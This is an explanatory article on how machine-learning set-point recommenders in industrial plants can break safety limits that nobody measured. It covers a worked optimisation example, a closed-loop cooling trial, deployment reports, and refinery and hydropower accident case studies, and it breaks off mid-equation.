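# Unmeasured safety limits when machine learning recommends changes to industrial plants

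## What plant recommenders do and how a safety limit can be missing

Refineries, power stations, chemical works and other large plants use automatic controllers to hold temperatures, pressures and flows at target values called set points. Good set points save fuel and raise output, and engineers have long used computers to help choose them. A recommender is a newer tool for this job that learns from the plant records, the stored history of sensor readings and set points, and proposes new set points. Its optimizer is the part that searches for the best ones.

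A recommender enforces a safety limit only if someone has written that limit into the optimizer, with a sensor reading or a set point to check it against. Such a limit is called a measured limit. Plants also have unmeasured limits, for which the optimizer has no usable reading or which nobody wrote down. The optimizer cannot check these, so it can propose settings that satisfy every limit on its list and still wreck equipment or hurt people.

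Suncor Energy, an oil-sands company, has used a recommender since January 2019 to increase its site's daily oil output. *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* (2022) estimates the benefit at tens of millions of dollars a year. Suncor's system runs in advisory mode, where a person must accept each change. In closed loop, the system applies changes itself, as a learning system did in a documented trial on two cooling plants. Vendors are moving towards closed loop. In June 2026 the control-system maker Honeywell announced a platform that both recommends changes and makes automated decisions, after a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026).

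### The layers of plant control

Process engineers think of control as a stack of layers. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes four. The bottom layer consists of field devices, which are sensors and actuators such as valves. The second layer consists of regulatory controllers, each of which keeps one variable at its set point. In a steam-heated vessel, for example, the control loop repeatedly compares the measured temperature with the set point and adjusts the steam valve to correct any difference. The most common type of controller uses a standard formula known as PID, and AIChE estimates that there are about 5 billion PID loops in the world. The third layer, advanced process control, coordinates the variables of a whole process unit. The top layer, production control, coordinates the units, because running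 each unit at its own best point does not necessarily maximize the site's profit.

Control Global's *Plant-Wide Control Approach* distinguishes the layers mainly by time scale, with economic optimization in the upper layers. A valve may move every second, while the set points above it may not change for hours.

Operators in the control room watch the readings, answer alarms and change set points by hand. The protection system, which uses separate equipment from the normal controls, shuts the plant down when it reaches a hard limit. It guards only against dangers that someone has identified and installed a sensor to detect.

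A recommender sits near the top of this stack. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, place recommendations to operators at the level of site-wide supervision, which also holds the historian, the database of plant records. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues favour much the same position for well-understood plants, with proven controllers maintaining stability and the learning system choosing economic targets for them. That division of labour is sensible, but good control in the lower layers doesn't protect against a bad set point from above, because a temperature controller holds a harmful target as steadily as a harmless one.

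### From physical equations to learned models

The older tool for choosing set points is real-time optimization, which uses a model based on the physics and chemistry of the process. In the traditional cycle, as described in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026), the software waits for the plant to reach a steady state, adjusts the model's parameters to fit the latest measurements, and solves for the most profitable set points. The controllers then move the plant to those set points, and the cycle repeats at the next steady state. Building such a model is slow and expensive, and plants have adopted the method less widely than one would expect from its economics. Physical equations also do not guarantee safety. According to *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021), any mismatch between model and plant leads to a state that is suboptimal and may violate constraints.

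A recommender replaces some or all of the equations with patterns from the plant records. Suncor's recommender needs no plant model as an input. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes another in enough detail to follow step by step. That system advises operators at four Chinese coal-fired power stations on how to burn coal more efficiently.

The team began with one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. They condensed these to 100 to 170 readings and 30 to 50 adjustable settings, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds, which typically left one to two million rows. They trained a neural network on these rows to predict the boiler's next state and its score from the present state and a proposed action. This network serves as a simulator, and a second program learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, from both real and simulated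 rows. The score gives a weight of 0.8 to combustion efficiency and 0.2 to cutting nitrogen oxides, and penalties apply when quantities such as load, internal pressure or temperature break their limits.

The second program uses reinforcement learning, in which a program works out from the consequences of actions which ones lead to the best total score over time. Such a program ordinarily learns by trying actions, which could be ruinous on a boiler. Zhan's team therefore used offline reinforcement learning, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as learning from previously collected data with no further collection. The program never tests an action on the plant, so all its information about the real boiler comes from what past operators chose to do.

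At the Nanning station, operators followed the system's advice at three loads, and combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% within about an hour. Zhan and colleagues also report safe operation at all four stations. However, the tests lasted between 1 and 1.5 hours, which is too short to reveal harm that builds up over months, such as corrosion.

Other designs are simpler or rely more on physics. In *A process optimality graph for prescriptive analytics*, Louw, Schulze-Hulbe and Bradshaw sort a plant's past operation into a few modes, rank the modes by performance, and advise the operator to repeat whatever action once led from the present mode to a better one. The chemical company Evonik described a hybrid design in November 2026. Its engineers built a physical simulation, checked it against operating data, simulated more than a million operating scenarios, and then trained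 fast AI models on the results. They did not want to rely on plant records alone, because these capture only a fraction of the states a plant can be in.

Whether a model is built from physics or learned from plant records affects which safety limits engineers can set. A physical model can calculate quantities that no sensor reads, such as the temperature deep inside a bed of catalyst, and engineers can then cap the calculated value. A model that learns only from records can predict only what the records contain. But physical models also cover only what their builders included, and equations meant to predict product yield will rarely cover the slow thinning of a pipe.

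### The problem in symbols

Write $u$ for the set points and $x$ for the current readings. The recommender has learned a predicted value $\hat V(x,u)$ and predictions $\hat g_i(x,u)$ of the quantities that have measured limits $c_i$. Its optimizer solves

$$\max_u \; \hat V(x,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat g_i(x,u) \le c_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The plant imposes one more condition:

$$h(x,z,u) \le H.$$

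Here $z$ stands for unrecorded conditions, such as the thickness of a deposit inside a tube, and $h$ is a quantity that causes damage above $H$. The optimizer's problem includes neither $z$ nor $h$. If the plant now runs at $u_0$, its hidden margin is $H - h(x,z,u_0)$, and a move to new set points is safe only if it raises $h$ by no more than this margin.

Leaving a limit out of a maximization can never lower the maximum. So even if the model predicts value perfectly, the optimizer's predicted value is at least as high as the best safe operation could deliver, and it is higher whenever the missing limit would have changed the answer. This error always makes the recommendation look better, unlike ordinary model noise, which can err in either direction.

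Putting a probability on safety does not help either. Bloor and colleagues define safety as a requirement that the plant's state stay inside a permitted region with probability at least $1-\delta$. However small $\delta$ is, the assurance covers only the limits used to define the region. The constrained Markov decision process, which is the standard framework for learning under limits and the one DeepThermal uses, gives a weaker assurance. It caps the expected total of the penalties, so single violations remain possible even for measured limits.

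### An example with two settings

Suppose a plant has two nonnegative settings, $a$ and $b$, and earns $10a + 6b$. The measured limit is $a + b \le 10$, perhaps because the pumps can deliver no more. The unmeasured limit is $2a + b \le 14$, which might be the stress limit of a pipe that has no gauge. Operators run the plant at $a = 4$ and $b = 5$.

| Operating point | $a$ | $b$ | Earnings | $a+b$ (measured limit 10) | $2a+b$ (unmeasured limit 14) |
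|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' usual point | 4 | 5 | 70 | 9 | 13 |
| One more unit of $a$ | 5 | 5 | 80 | 10 | 15 |
| Best safe point | 4 | 6 | 76 | 10 | 14 |
| Optimizer's choice | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 20 |

In the optimizer's problem, a unit of $a$ and a unit of $b$ count equally toward the measured limit, but $a$ earns more. The optimizer therefore recommends (10, 0), with predicted earnings of 100, which is 30 more than the operators make. On the real plant, following this recommendation would push the hidden quantity to 20.

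The best point within both limits is (4, 6), which earns 76. The operators were earning 6 less than that, so a recommender can help them. The other 24 of the predicted gain comes from breaking a limit that the optimizer does not include. Moving from (4, 6) to (10, 0) replaces six units of $b$ with six of $a$, and each unit replaced adds 4 to earnings and 1 to the stress on the pipe.

More accurate predictions of earnings would not help here, because the optimizer already predicts earnings perfectly. Moving gradually does not solve the problem either. The hidden margin at (4, 5) is 1. Changing $a$ by half a unit uses up that margin, and changing $a$ by a whole unit takes the plant past the limit, even though it looks like a modest step towards much higher earnings.

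Savings at real plants are ambiguous in the same way. At Evonik, specific steam consumption fell by around 6% in the first applications of the hybrid system. Operators of such plants have often used extra energy to keep a margin on product quality, and the system looks for the best balance between quality and energy use. Staff can test product quality to check whether the smaller margin is still enough. If the old margin had also been protecting a pipe that nobody measures, the steam figures would have looked just as good.

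### Three ways for a limit to be missing

Sometimes no instrument exists to measure the quantity that needs a limit. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that sensors do not fully capture the state inside a coal boiler, because parts of it are so hot and under such high pressure. It may still be possible to infer the missing quantity from other readings, but only if those readings determine it. Louw and colleagues say their method assumes that the online measurements determine the plant's state. When the measurements are insufficient, they write, the remedy is instrumentation rather than machine learning.

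In other plants a reading exists, but it is wrong or never reaches the optimizer. If a gauge is stuck, the optimizer checks the limit against a false number. The reading may also be stored in another system. CISA and ASD's ACSC list segregated networks, proprietary formats and a multitude of suppliers among the usual obstacles to combining industrial data. Engineers can also lose readings while preparing the data. DeepThermal's developers merged some sensors that monitor similar states into single values to keep the problem small. If an engineer did this by averaging two thermometers on the same bank of tubes, one at 540 degrees and the other at 580, the average of 560 would pass a limit of 570 even though one tube had already exceeded it.

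Other limits have never been written down. The sensor may work and its readings may be recorded, yet no rule defines which values are dangerous. Bloor and colleagues say only that "known operational limits" can be encoded, and accident investigations reveal others. Some limits hold only in certain conditions, which makes them easier to overlook. In *Beware of the state*, Tan, Hollender and colleagues point out that identical behaviour in the data can be normal in one operating state of a plant and the sign of a fault in another. For example, a gas-fired power station may behave differently depending on which fuel gas dominates. The plant's state at a given time is often undocumented, and manual operations can change it. If a temperature is safe on one fuel and unsafe on the other, the records may include every temperature reading without showing which fuel was in use.

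These cases need very different repairs, so it helps to know which one has happened. A new sensor doesn't help when nobody has written the limit down; someone has to ask the people who know the plant. The cases also differ in whether the protection system can act. If it has its own working sensor for a quantity that the optimizer lacks, a bad recommendation ends in an expensive shutdown. Where there is no instrument or no written limit, the protection system has nothing to act on either.

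### When the limit is known but the prediction is poor

An optimizer can also break a limit it includes because its model predicts the limited quantity badly. This is dangerous too, but measurements can reveal the error. Suppose the pipe in the example has a working gauge and the optimizer includes the limit of 14, but its model wrongly calculates the stress as $a + b$. At (4, 5), the model predicts 9 and the gauge reads 13, so anyone who compares the two can see that the model is wrong before the plant's settings change.

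Engineers have a systematic way to use such gaps, called modifier adaptation. As *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) sets out, it adds one correction to the model's limits for the gap in value and another for the gap in slope. The value gap here is 4. By itself that correction is too weak, since it turns the limit into $a + b + 4 \le 14$ and leaves (10, 0) as the best choice. But small trial moves would show the stress rising by 2 for each unit of $a$, where the model has 1. With both corrections the predicted stress becomes

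$$a + b + 4 + (a - 4) = 2a + b,$$

which is exactly right, and the optimizer now chooses (4, 6).

The responses of real plants curve, so a correction holds only near the point where the engineers took the measurements, and they must repeat it after each move. According to *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, the method recovers the plant's true optimum despite a flawed model, provided the model has the correct curvature there. The plant may also exceed the limit before the engineers have made enough corrections. Still, the procedure improves with use, because each move yields a new reading to compare with the prediction. Without the gauge, the engineers can't find the gap between reading and prediction or correct the slope, and another ten years of records could contain nothing that contradicts the model.

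### How operators' habits keep a plant safe and leave no rule

A plant can run safely for years beside a limit that nobody measures, because its operators keep to settings that have worked. Perhaps the pipe in the example once shook badly when $a$ went above 5, so a supervisor told the shift to keep $a$ around 4. New operators learned 4 as the normal value, and the supervisor later retired. The plant stays near (4, 5), and the stress stays near 13.

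The plant records from those years show $a$ near 4, $b$ near 5 and no failures. They have no column for stress, and without failures a learning program has nothing bad to associate with high values of $a$. The records show that operators avoided such values, but they would look the same if the operators had done so because the feed was expensive or because an old instruction sheet gave 4 as the standard setting. No algorithm can recover $2a + b \le 14$ from them. Records contain less information about a danger when operators avoid it more reliably.

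An occasional departure from habit can even mislead. Suppose one shift ran the plant at (5, 4) for a day. Earnings rose to 74, the stress reached 14 without passing it, and nothing broke. A program would correctly learn from that day that swapping $b$ for $a$ raises earnings by 4 units each time, but it would learn nothing about where to stop. Operators also respond to sounds, smells and other signs that no sensor stores, so their habits can distort what the records seem to show about cause and effect (a problem known as confounding).

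Operators' habits limit what the data covers. Data support is the range of conditions and settings that the plant records cover well enough to learn from, and it ends where operators rarely or never ran the plant, for whatever reason. Designers can use this limit: Suncor's optimizer stays near the plant's historical behaviour, and DeepThermal gives lower scores to simulated actions in regions where the records are thin. A recommender that stays close to habit gets some of the habit's protection without containing the rule behind it. But if it stayed too close, it would have nothing to recommend. Zhan and colleagues built their simulator partly to get beyond the stereotyped strategies of human operators, and some of those strategies may be old precautions.

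Discarding old data is often good practice, but it can make this problem worse. DeepThermal's developers leave out very old records because boilers change and deteriorate, so old patterns may no longer apply. That is reasonable for predicting combustion, but the discarded records may include the day the pipe shook, while all the remaining ones reflect the habit operators learned from it.

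## One documented trial: a learning system running two cooling plants

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) found that field uses of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models are rare and mostly poorly documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the exceptions. Engineers from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems, put a learning system in closed-loop control of two cooling plants. The paper covers the failures in as much detail as the savings.

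The engineers had to turn people's knowledge of the cooling plant into a list of limits, and learn what each setting does from records in which the settings hardly changed. Anyone building a recommender for a refinery faces the same two tasks, though a refinery is far more dangerous than a cooling plant.

### The data-centre work that came before

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling changes to the operators of Google's data centres. Its developers reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, but critics later said the figure lacked peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But Gamble and Gao (2018) write in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*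 that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and that the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand.

By August 2018 a successor was running in closed loop. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different actions would use, and sent the best one to the site. The software checked each action against a list of limits defined by the operators, and the site's control system checked it again against a second list. Operators could switch out of AI control at any time. The developers also kept the system within a narrower operating range than they might have, accepting smaller savings. Even so, its improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. The double check protects against corrupted messages and faulty calculations, but not against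 an action that breaks a limit missing from both lists.

Rawat does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because public sources don't establish whether it was a simpler kind of predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to it.

### The two plants and their old controller

One plant in the later trial cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Such plants chill water and pump it through the buildings, where it absorbs heat. Chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporation. Colder water from the towers lets the chillers use less electricity, but the towers use more to produce it.

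A rule-based controller normally ran each plant, switching machines on and off and giving them their set points. The learning system took over most of these choices (12 at one site), including water temperatures, the flow through the pumps, and the number of pumps and towers in use. The low-level controllers that hold each set point stayed in place.

### How the system chose its settings

The team trained ten neural networks on the plant records. Each network takes in 50 readings and 12 settings and predicts 25 numbers. One is the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. Each of the other 24 corresponds to a limit on a reading and is the highest or lowest value that reading will reach in that time. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order, so they tend to disagree where the data are sparse. The team retrained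 them daily.

Every five minutes the program went through these steps:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on the settings themselves. Most are close to the current settings and a few are far away.
2. For each combination $a$, it works out the average of the ten networks' predictions, $\mu$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$, which shows how much they disagree.
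3. It rejects combinations that seem likely to break a limit on a reading. If the upper limit is $u$, it keeps $a$ only when $\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le u$. With a limit of 45 degrees, an average prediction of 44.6 passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.6.
4. In 95% of cycles, it picks the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu_E(a) + \sigma_E(a)$, where $E$ stands for energy use.
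5. In the other 5%, it explores. It draws at random from the remaining combinations and favours those with a low $\mu_E(a) - \sigma_E(a)$, which could prove very efficient precisely because the networks disagree about them.
6. It sends its choice to the building's control system, which runs its own safety checks and may alter the action before passing it to the machines.

The program can guarantee the limits on settings, because it chooses the settings. The limits on readings hold only if the predictions are right.

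Exploration gives the networks varied data to learn from. The program makes a decision every five minutes, so exploring 5% of the time means about 14 experiments a day. It selects these experiments partly because their outcomes are uncertain. Each has passed the check in step 3, but that check covers only the 24 listed limits. The networks make no predictions about unmeasured limits, so differences between their predictions do not reflect uncertainty about those limits.

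Some choices did not fit a 15-minute horizon. To reduce wear, each chiller could turn on or off at most once every two hours, so the team wrote separate rules for the number of chillers running. They left out the order in which the chillers take turns, which changes only every few weeks. Slow damage also falls outside a 15-minute horizon, even if a sensor records it.

### The savings and how the team measured them

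Each test lasted three months. The learning system and the old controller ran on alternate days, so that weather and demand would be similar for both. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within each group.

Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with a strong baseline: the old controllers, which engineers had tuned before the trial. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder to give the chillers colder water. The system saved most in cool weather and at low load, when the machines had capacity to spare. Luo and colleagues plot one site's results from July to November 2021, and the savings there grew over that period. They suggest that more data, software fixes or the autumn weather could explain this, but they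 could not tell which.

The learning system kept readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did, which is good evidence about measured limits. But the two controllers ran the same machines on alternating days, which is a poor way to detect slow damage. If the learning system had worn out a pump faster, the old controller would have been running the same worn pump the next day, and most of the difference would not have shown up in the comparison. Rawat classes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

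### Writing down 83 limits

Before the trial, the developers met with Trane and the facility managers to list every limit the system had to respect. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a limit. Listing all the limits in advance was much harder, and nobody had ever asked them to do it. The list eventually reached 59 limits on settings and 24 on readings.

Some were complicated. One had this form:

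$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3 + \max\big(h_1,\, \min\big(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1 - l_1}{h_2 - l_2}(o_1 - l_2)\big)\big)\Big).$$

Here $t_1$ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either readings or values the manager chose, which could change over time. If $h_1$ is below $l_1$ and $l_2$ is below $h_2$, the inner part is a target that depends on $o_1$. It stays at $l_1$ until $o_1$ reaches $l_2$, falls linearly to $h_1$ as $o_1$ rises to $h_2$, and then stays there. The temperature may be up to 3 degrees above the target but never above $h_3$. The manager may simply have wanted colder water on hotter days.

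The errors that Luo and colleagues describe in the list were limits that were too strict. Some were discovered when limits contradicted one another and left the program no combination to choose from. Others were discovered when the engineers compared the system's decisions with the old controller's and saw that the new list forbade something sensible the old controller had done. The engineers then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

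Neither method works well for finding a missing limit. A program with too few limits never runs out of allowed combinations. It may take actions that the old controller never took, but so does any system that improves on the old controller, and colder tower water was one such change, so someone has to recognize which unfamiliar actions are dangerous.

A limit can also fail even when it is on the list. While cleaning the data, the team found stuck sensors, physically impossible values, and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits. For example, if an upper limit is 45°F but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 59°F gives a reading of 15, which passes the check.

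### When the networks ignored the settings

At first, the networks' predictions often did not change when the engineers changed the settings. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings had the same value throughout its records, and the networks could not learn what those settings did. A network could predict energy use with a low average error from the weather and the load alone, but still be useless for choosing settings.

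This is also a safety problem, because the same networks predict whether an action will break a limit. If those predictions don't change with the settings, step 3 lets through either all 100,000 combinations or none.

The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the network's input and comparing the predicted effect with the one they expected. In the records, two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of cooling), but less at 800 tons. Early versions of the network predicted no difference. The team used expert knowledge and analysis of the records to build tests for a few dozen such relationships. The combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

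To fix the fault, the team cut the inputs from 176 available readings to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. They accepted a larger average error in some cases to get better estimates of the settings' effects. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps, which use a lot of power, affects total energy use. So the team stopped training on the old controller's records and used only data from days when the learning system was in control. This data was about a tenth the size of the old records, but it contained deliberate variation.

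Training on the new data alone helped, although the trial was too short to measure how much each repair contributed. Training this way also discarded whatever information the old records held about conditions that had not yet occurred under the new system. The tests can check only relationships that someone expected in advance.

### A sensor that was two degrees out

One of the system's successes involved a faulty sensor. A master sensor measured the temperature of the water going out to the buildings, which had a limit of 45°F. Each chiller also had its own sensor, which it used to hold its set point. The two should have agreed closely, but one chiller's sensor read 2 degrees higher than the master, so a set point of 45 produced a master reading of 43. The system learned from the data that it could save energy by raising the set point to 47, which brought the master reading to exactly 45.

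Luo and colleagues treat the master sensor as correct and do not discuss what would happen if it were wrong. The following is an inference from their numbers, not one of their findings. Suppose the chiller's sensor is accurate and the master reads 2 degrees too low.

| Chiller set point | Master sensor reads | Actual water temperature if the chiller's sensor is wrong | Actual water temperature if the master sensor is wrong |
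|---|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 43°F | 43°F | 45°F |
| 47°F | 45°F | 45°F | 47°F |

The two sensors give the same readings in both cases, so the system would learn the same correction. That correction removes 2 degrees of needless cooling in one case, but in the other it takes the water 2 degrees past the limit while the master sensor still shows a safe temperature. A system that did not learn the correction would have stayed at 45 degrees and been safe in both cases. The automatic checks would not catch the error if they compared the same master reading with the same limit. An engineer with a third, calibrated thermometer could find out within minutes which case applies.

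The old controller in this example left 2 degrees between the master reading and its limit, possibly unintentionally. An optimizer that saves money by moving towards a limit will use up that kind of margin, and the plant's safety will then depend on the sensor's accuracy. People in a building would notice warm, damp air and complain, but nobody would feel the difference inside a reactor.

An error in the chiller's own sensor is easier to catch. When someone recalibrated chiller sensors during the project, the readings jumped. A system still using a set point of 47 would then have sent out water at 47, but an accurate master sensor would have shown the violation at once.

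### Handing control back

The old controller ran the plant by default, and the learning system's recommendations had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. The old controller took over again automatically if the learning system broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no action because of a software bug or conflicting limits. The developers and Trane could also switch the learning system off by hand whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Someone at Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

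Requiring a person to restart the system is a good rule because someone then has to ask why it stopped. But the automatic return relied on the same list of limits as the optimizer, so the only protection for an unmeasured limit was that a person might feel uneasy and step in in time. These plants also had a tuned controller that could safely take over, which not every plant has.

### Where deployment stands in 2026

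Closed-loop control has since spread, though the amount of public evidence varies widely. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The Japanese control-systems maker Yokogawa (2025) announced that its learning agents were controlling part of the Fadhili gas plant, owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Other first-hand reports come from plants where people still make the decisions.

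| Source | Plant | Mode | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Two cooling plants | Closed loop | 9% and 13% less energy | Old controller on alternate days |
| Zhan, Zhu and colleagues | Data centre in China | Closed loop | 14% to 21% less cooling energy | Old controllers in periods of similar load |
| Yokogawa | Fadhili gas plant | Closed loop | 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Earlier operation |
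| Hydrocarbon Processing | Borouge petrochemical complex, Ruwais | Recommendations and automated decisions | Potential gains only | No comparison given |
| Evonik | Chemical plants at Marl and Antwerp | Advisory | About 6% less steam, over 8.8% less CO₂ | Earlier operation |
| Zhan and colleagues | Four coal-fired power stations | Advisory | Combustion efficiency up by as much as 0.52% | The start of each test |

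The Chinese data centre provides the second most detailed evidence, after the cooling trial. Its operator let the system control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room at first, then 6, then all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the team saw no violation of the temperature limits. The savings are harder to judge because the measure counts the electricity used by the air-cooling units in the server rooms but not by the chillers that supply their cold water. The system saved fan power partly by opening the water valves slightly wider, so some of the electricity use may have shifted to the chillers. The 21% saving also comes from comparing a single day in November with parts of two days in May. In a closer comparison, four units ran under the system for 14 days and then under the old controllers for the next 14, and the system used less energy at every level of server load.

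At Fadhili, the agents control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Yokogawa calls its figures initial results and says a detailed evaluation is under way. If the plant now circulates less amine for the same amount of gas, each litre has to carry more acid gas, which could corrode the pipes faster. The announcement gives no corrosion measurements.

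DeepThermal, the coal-plant recommender, has good sensor data but a weak comparison. In its short tests, the researchers compared combustion at the end with combustion at the start. They had no second boiler or alternate day to show what would have happened without the recommendations. The oxygen left in the flue gas fell, which usually means less heat is escaping with surplus air. Surplus air also provides a margin against incomplete burning. The unburnt carbon in the ash fell too, so that margin seems to have been large enough, at least for that hour.

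Evonik's system, which its subsidiary Oxeno calls COMPAS, helps operators separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from very similar molecules. It shows a recommendation within seconds. Oxeno's engineers expect eventual savings of 9% to 18%.

The Ruwais system is the hardest to judge. Honeywell designed it to spot abnormal situations early and act on the operator's behalf, and Borouge plans further work to demonstrate its potential before deciding how widely to use it. Honeywell also expects it to help less experienced operators run plants as veterans retire, though knowledge of unwritten limits may be lost when they do.

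## Finding the safety limits that no instrument records

Many unwritten limits become known only when investigators examine a wrecked plant. The three accidents described here happened at plants run by people and conventional automatic controls, without machine learning, so they are no evidence of how often a recommender would do harm. They do show in detail how a plant's settings can be chosen without considering a dangerous quantity, and a recommender at any of these plants could have left out the same quantity.

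### Tesoro Anacortes: a heat exchanger judged by its design

The Tesoro refinery at Anacortes, in Washington State, used two parallel banks of three heat exchangers each to warm naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, and hydrogen on their way to a reactor. On 2 April 2010, workers were putting one bank back into service after cleaning while the other kept running. The procedure called for one operator outside, but a supervisor had asked for five more because these startups often caused leaks. The middle exchanger of the running bank burst. Hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500°F escaped and caught fire, killing seven employees. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its findings in *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014).

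The cause was high-temperature hydrogen attack. Hydrogen atoms pass into hot carbon steel and react with its carbon to form methane, whose molecules are too large to escape. The trapped gas opens fissures inside the steel, which join into cracks and weaken it. The damage can be microscopic and confined to small areas, often beside welds, and few inspectors have the skill to find it.

A steel's vulnerability to hydrogen attack depends on its temperature and on the hydrogen partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen. If half the molecules in a gas at 500 pounds per square inch are hydrogen, the hydrogen partial pressure is 250 pounds per square inch. Refiners compare the temperature and partial pressure with the Nelson curves, which the American Petroleum Institute (API) has published since 1970. Engineers assumed that hydrogen attack could not occur below the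 curve for a given steel.

Tesoro did not monitor the actual conditions in the exchanger that burst, although CSB found that it could have. The corrosion experts Tesoro hired relied mainly on the temperatures and pressures that the designers had calculated. Those figures made the exchanger look less vulnerable than CSB's later estimates did. Deposits build up inside an exchanger's tubes and change how much heat each part transfers, so real temperatures can differ from the design figures even when every pump and valve works normally.

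Measurements would have helped, but perhaps not enough. CSB's computer model suggests that the hottest section was above the Nelson curve at times, and company procedures would then have required an inspection for hydrogen attack. But that section had a protective stainless-steel lining. According to the same model, the unlined steel that burst was below the curve, where engineers considered it safe. The curves are based on past failures, whose conditions companies reported themselves in vague and inconsistent terms. CSB concluded that refiners cannot depend on the carbon-steel curve. Its own model also has weaknesses, because Tesoro had collected so little data that the investigators had to assume where the deposits lay.

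An inaccurate published limit is a harder problem for a recommender than a missing sensor. If Tesoro's engineers had installed thermometers and entered the Nelson curve as a measured limit, an optimizer could have run the unlined steel hotter, up to the curve, even though the steel was already cracking below it. Anyone who takes a limit from a published standard should find out what evidence supports it and how close to it other plants have run safely.

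### Sayano-Shushenskaya: a regulator and a shaking turbine

The Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Siberia is Russia's largest and has ten turbines of 640 megawatts (MW) each. It normally ran at a steady output while another station, Bratskaya, adjusted its output to meet the changing demand of the region's aluminium smelters. After a fire at Bratskaya on 16 August 2009, Sayano-Shushenskaya took over that job, and a new automatic regulator divided the required output among its turbines. Operators had chosen Unit 2 to respond first to changes in demand.

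Each of these turbines has a band of output in which swirling water shakes the machine. Water Power Magazine, citing the official investigation, lists Unit 2's output as acceptable up to 265 MW, unacceptable from 265 to 570 MW, acceptable from 570 to 640 MW, and prohibited above that. Between midnight and 2:30 a.m. on 17 August, the load on Unit 2 changed 12 times. The unit crossed the unacceptable zone about six times in the hours before the accident, and at 8:13 it was carrying 475 MW, well inside it. Twenty-five seconds later its load fell to zero. The turbine and generator shot upward, and water burst into the hall at full pressure. *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update*, by the hydropower engineer Frank Hamill, reports that the accident killed 75 people and injured 13.

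Instruments at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant measured vibration of 840 micrometres at one unit's turbine bearing, against a permitted maximum of 160, according to the Investigative Committee of Russia. The next worst unit was at 200, according to Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022). The vibration had been growing for months, and many of the dead belonged to a team that was investigating it. Yet no automatic trip shut the unit down when it passed the maximum, and it stayed under automatic load control. According to Engineering New Zealand, operators assumed the newly refurbished unit was in the best condition and turned off alarms that kept sounding. Another account, cited in Water Power Magazine, is that the unit's vibration monitoring was out of service.

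Rostekhnadzor, the Russian industrial safety agency, attributed the accident to metal fatigue. Prolonged vibration had cracked the studs that held down the turbine cover. Of the 80 studs, 41 had fatigue fractures and 6 had no nuts.

Hamill doubts that weak studs are a sufficient explanation. He estimates that flowing water pressed the running turbine down with about 7,500 tonnes of force, so the cover should have stayed in place even without studs. Units 7 and 9 also appear to have been thrust upward, and it would be a strange coincidence if their studs had worn out at the same moment. He proposes that when Unit 2 lost its load, the gates that let in water closed too fast. The water below the turbine kept flowing away and left a pocket of vapour, then rushed back and struck the cover. Engineers call such a shock water hammer. When a column of water stops suddenly, the pressure rises by the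 equivalent of a column of height

$$\Delta H = \frac{c\,\Delta V}{g} = \frac{900 \times 8.5}{9.81} \approx 780 \text{ metres},$$

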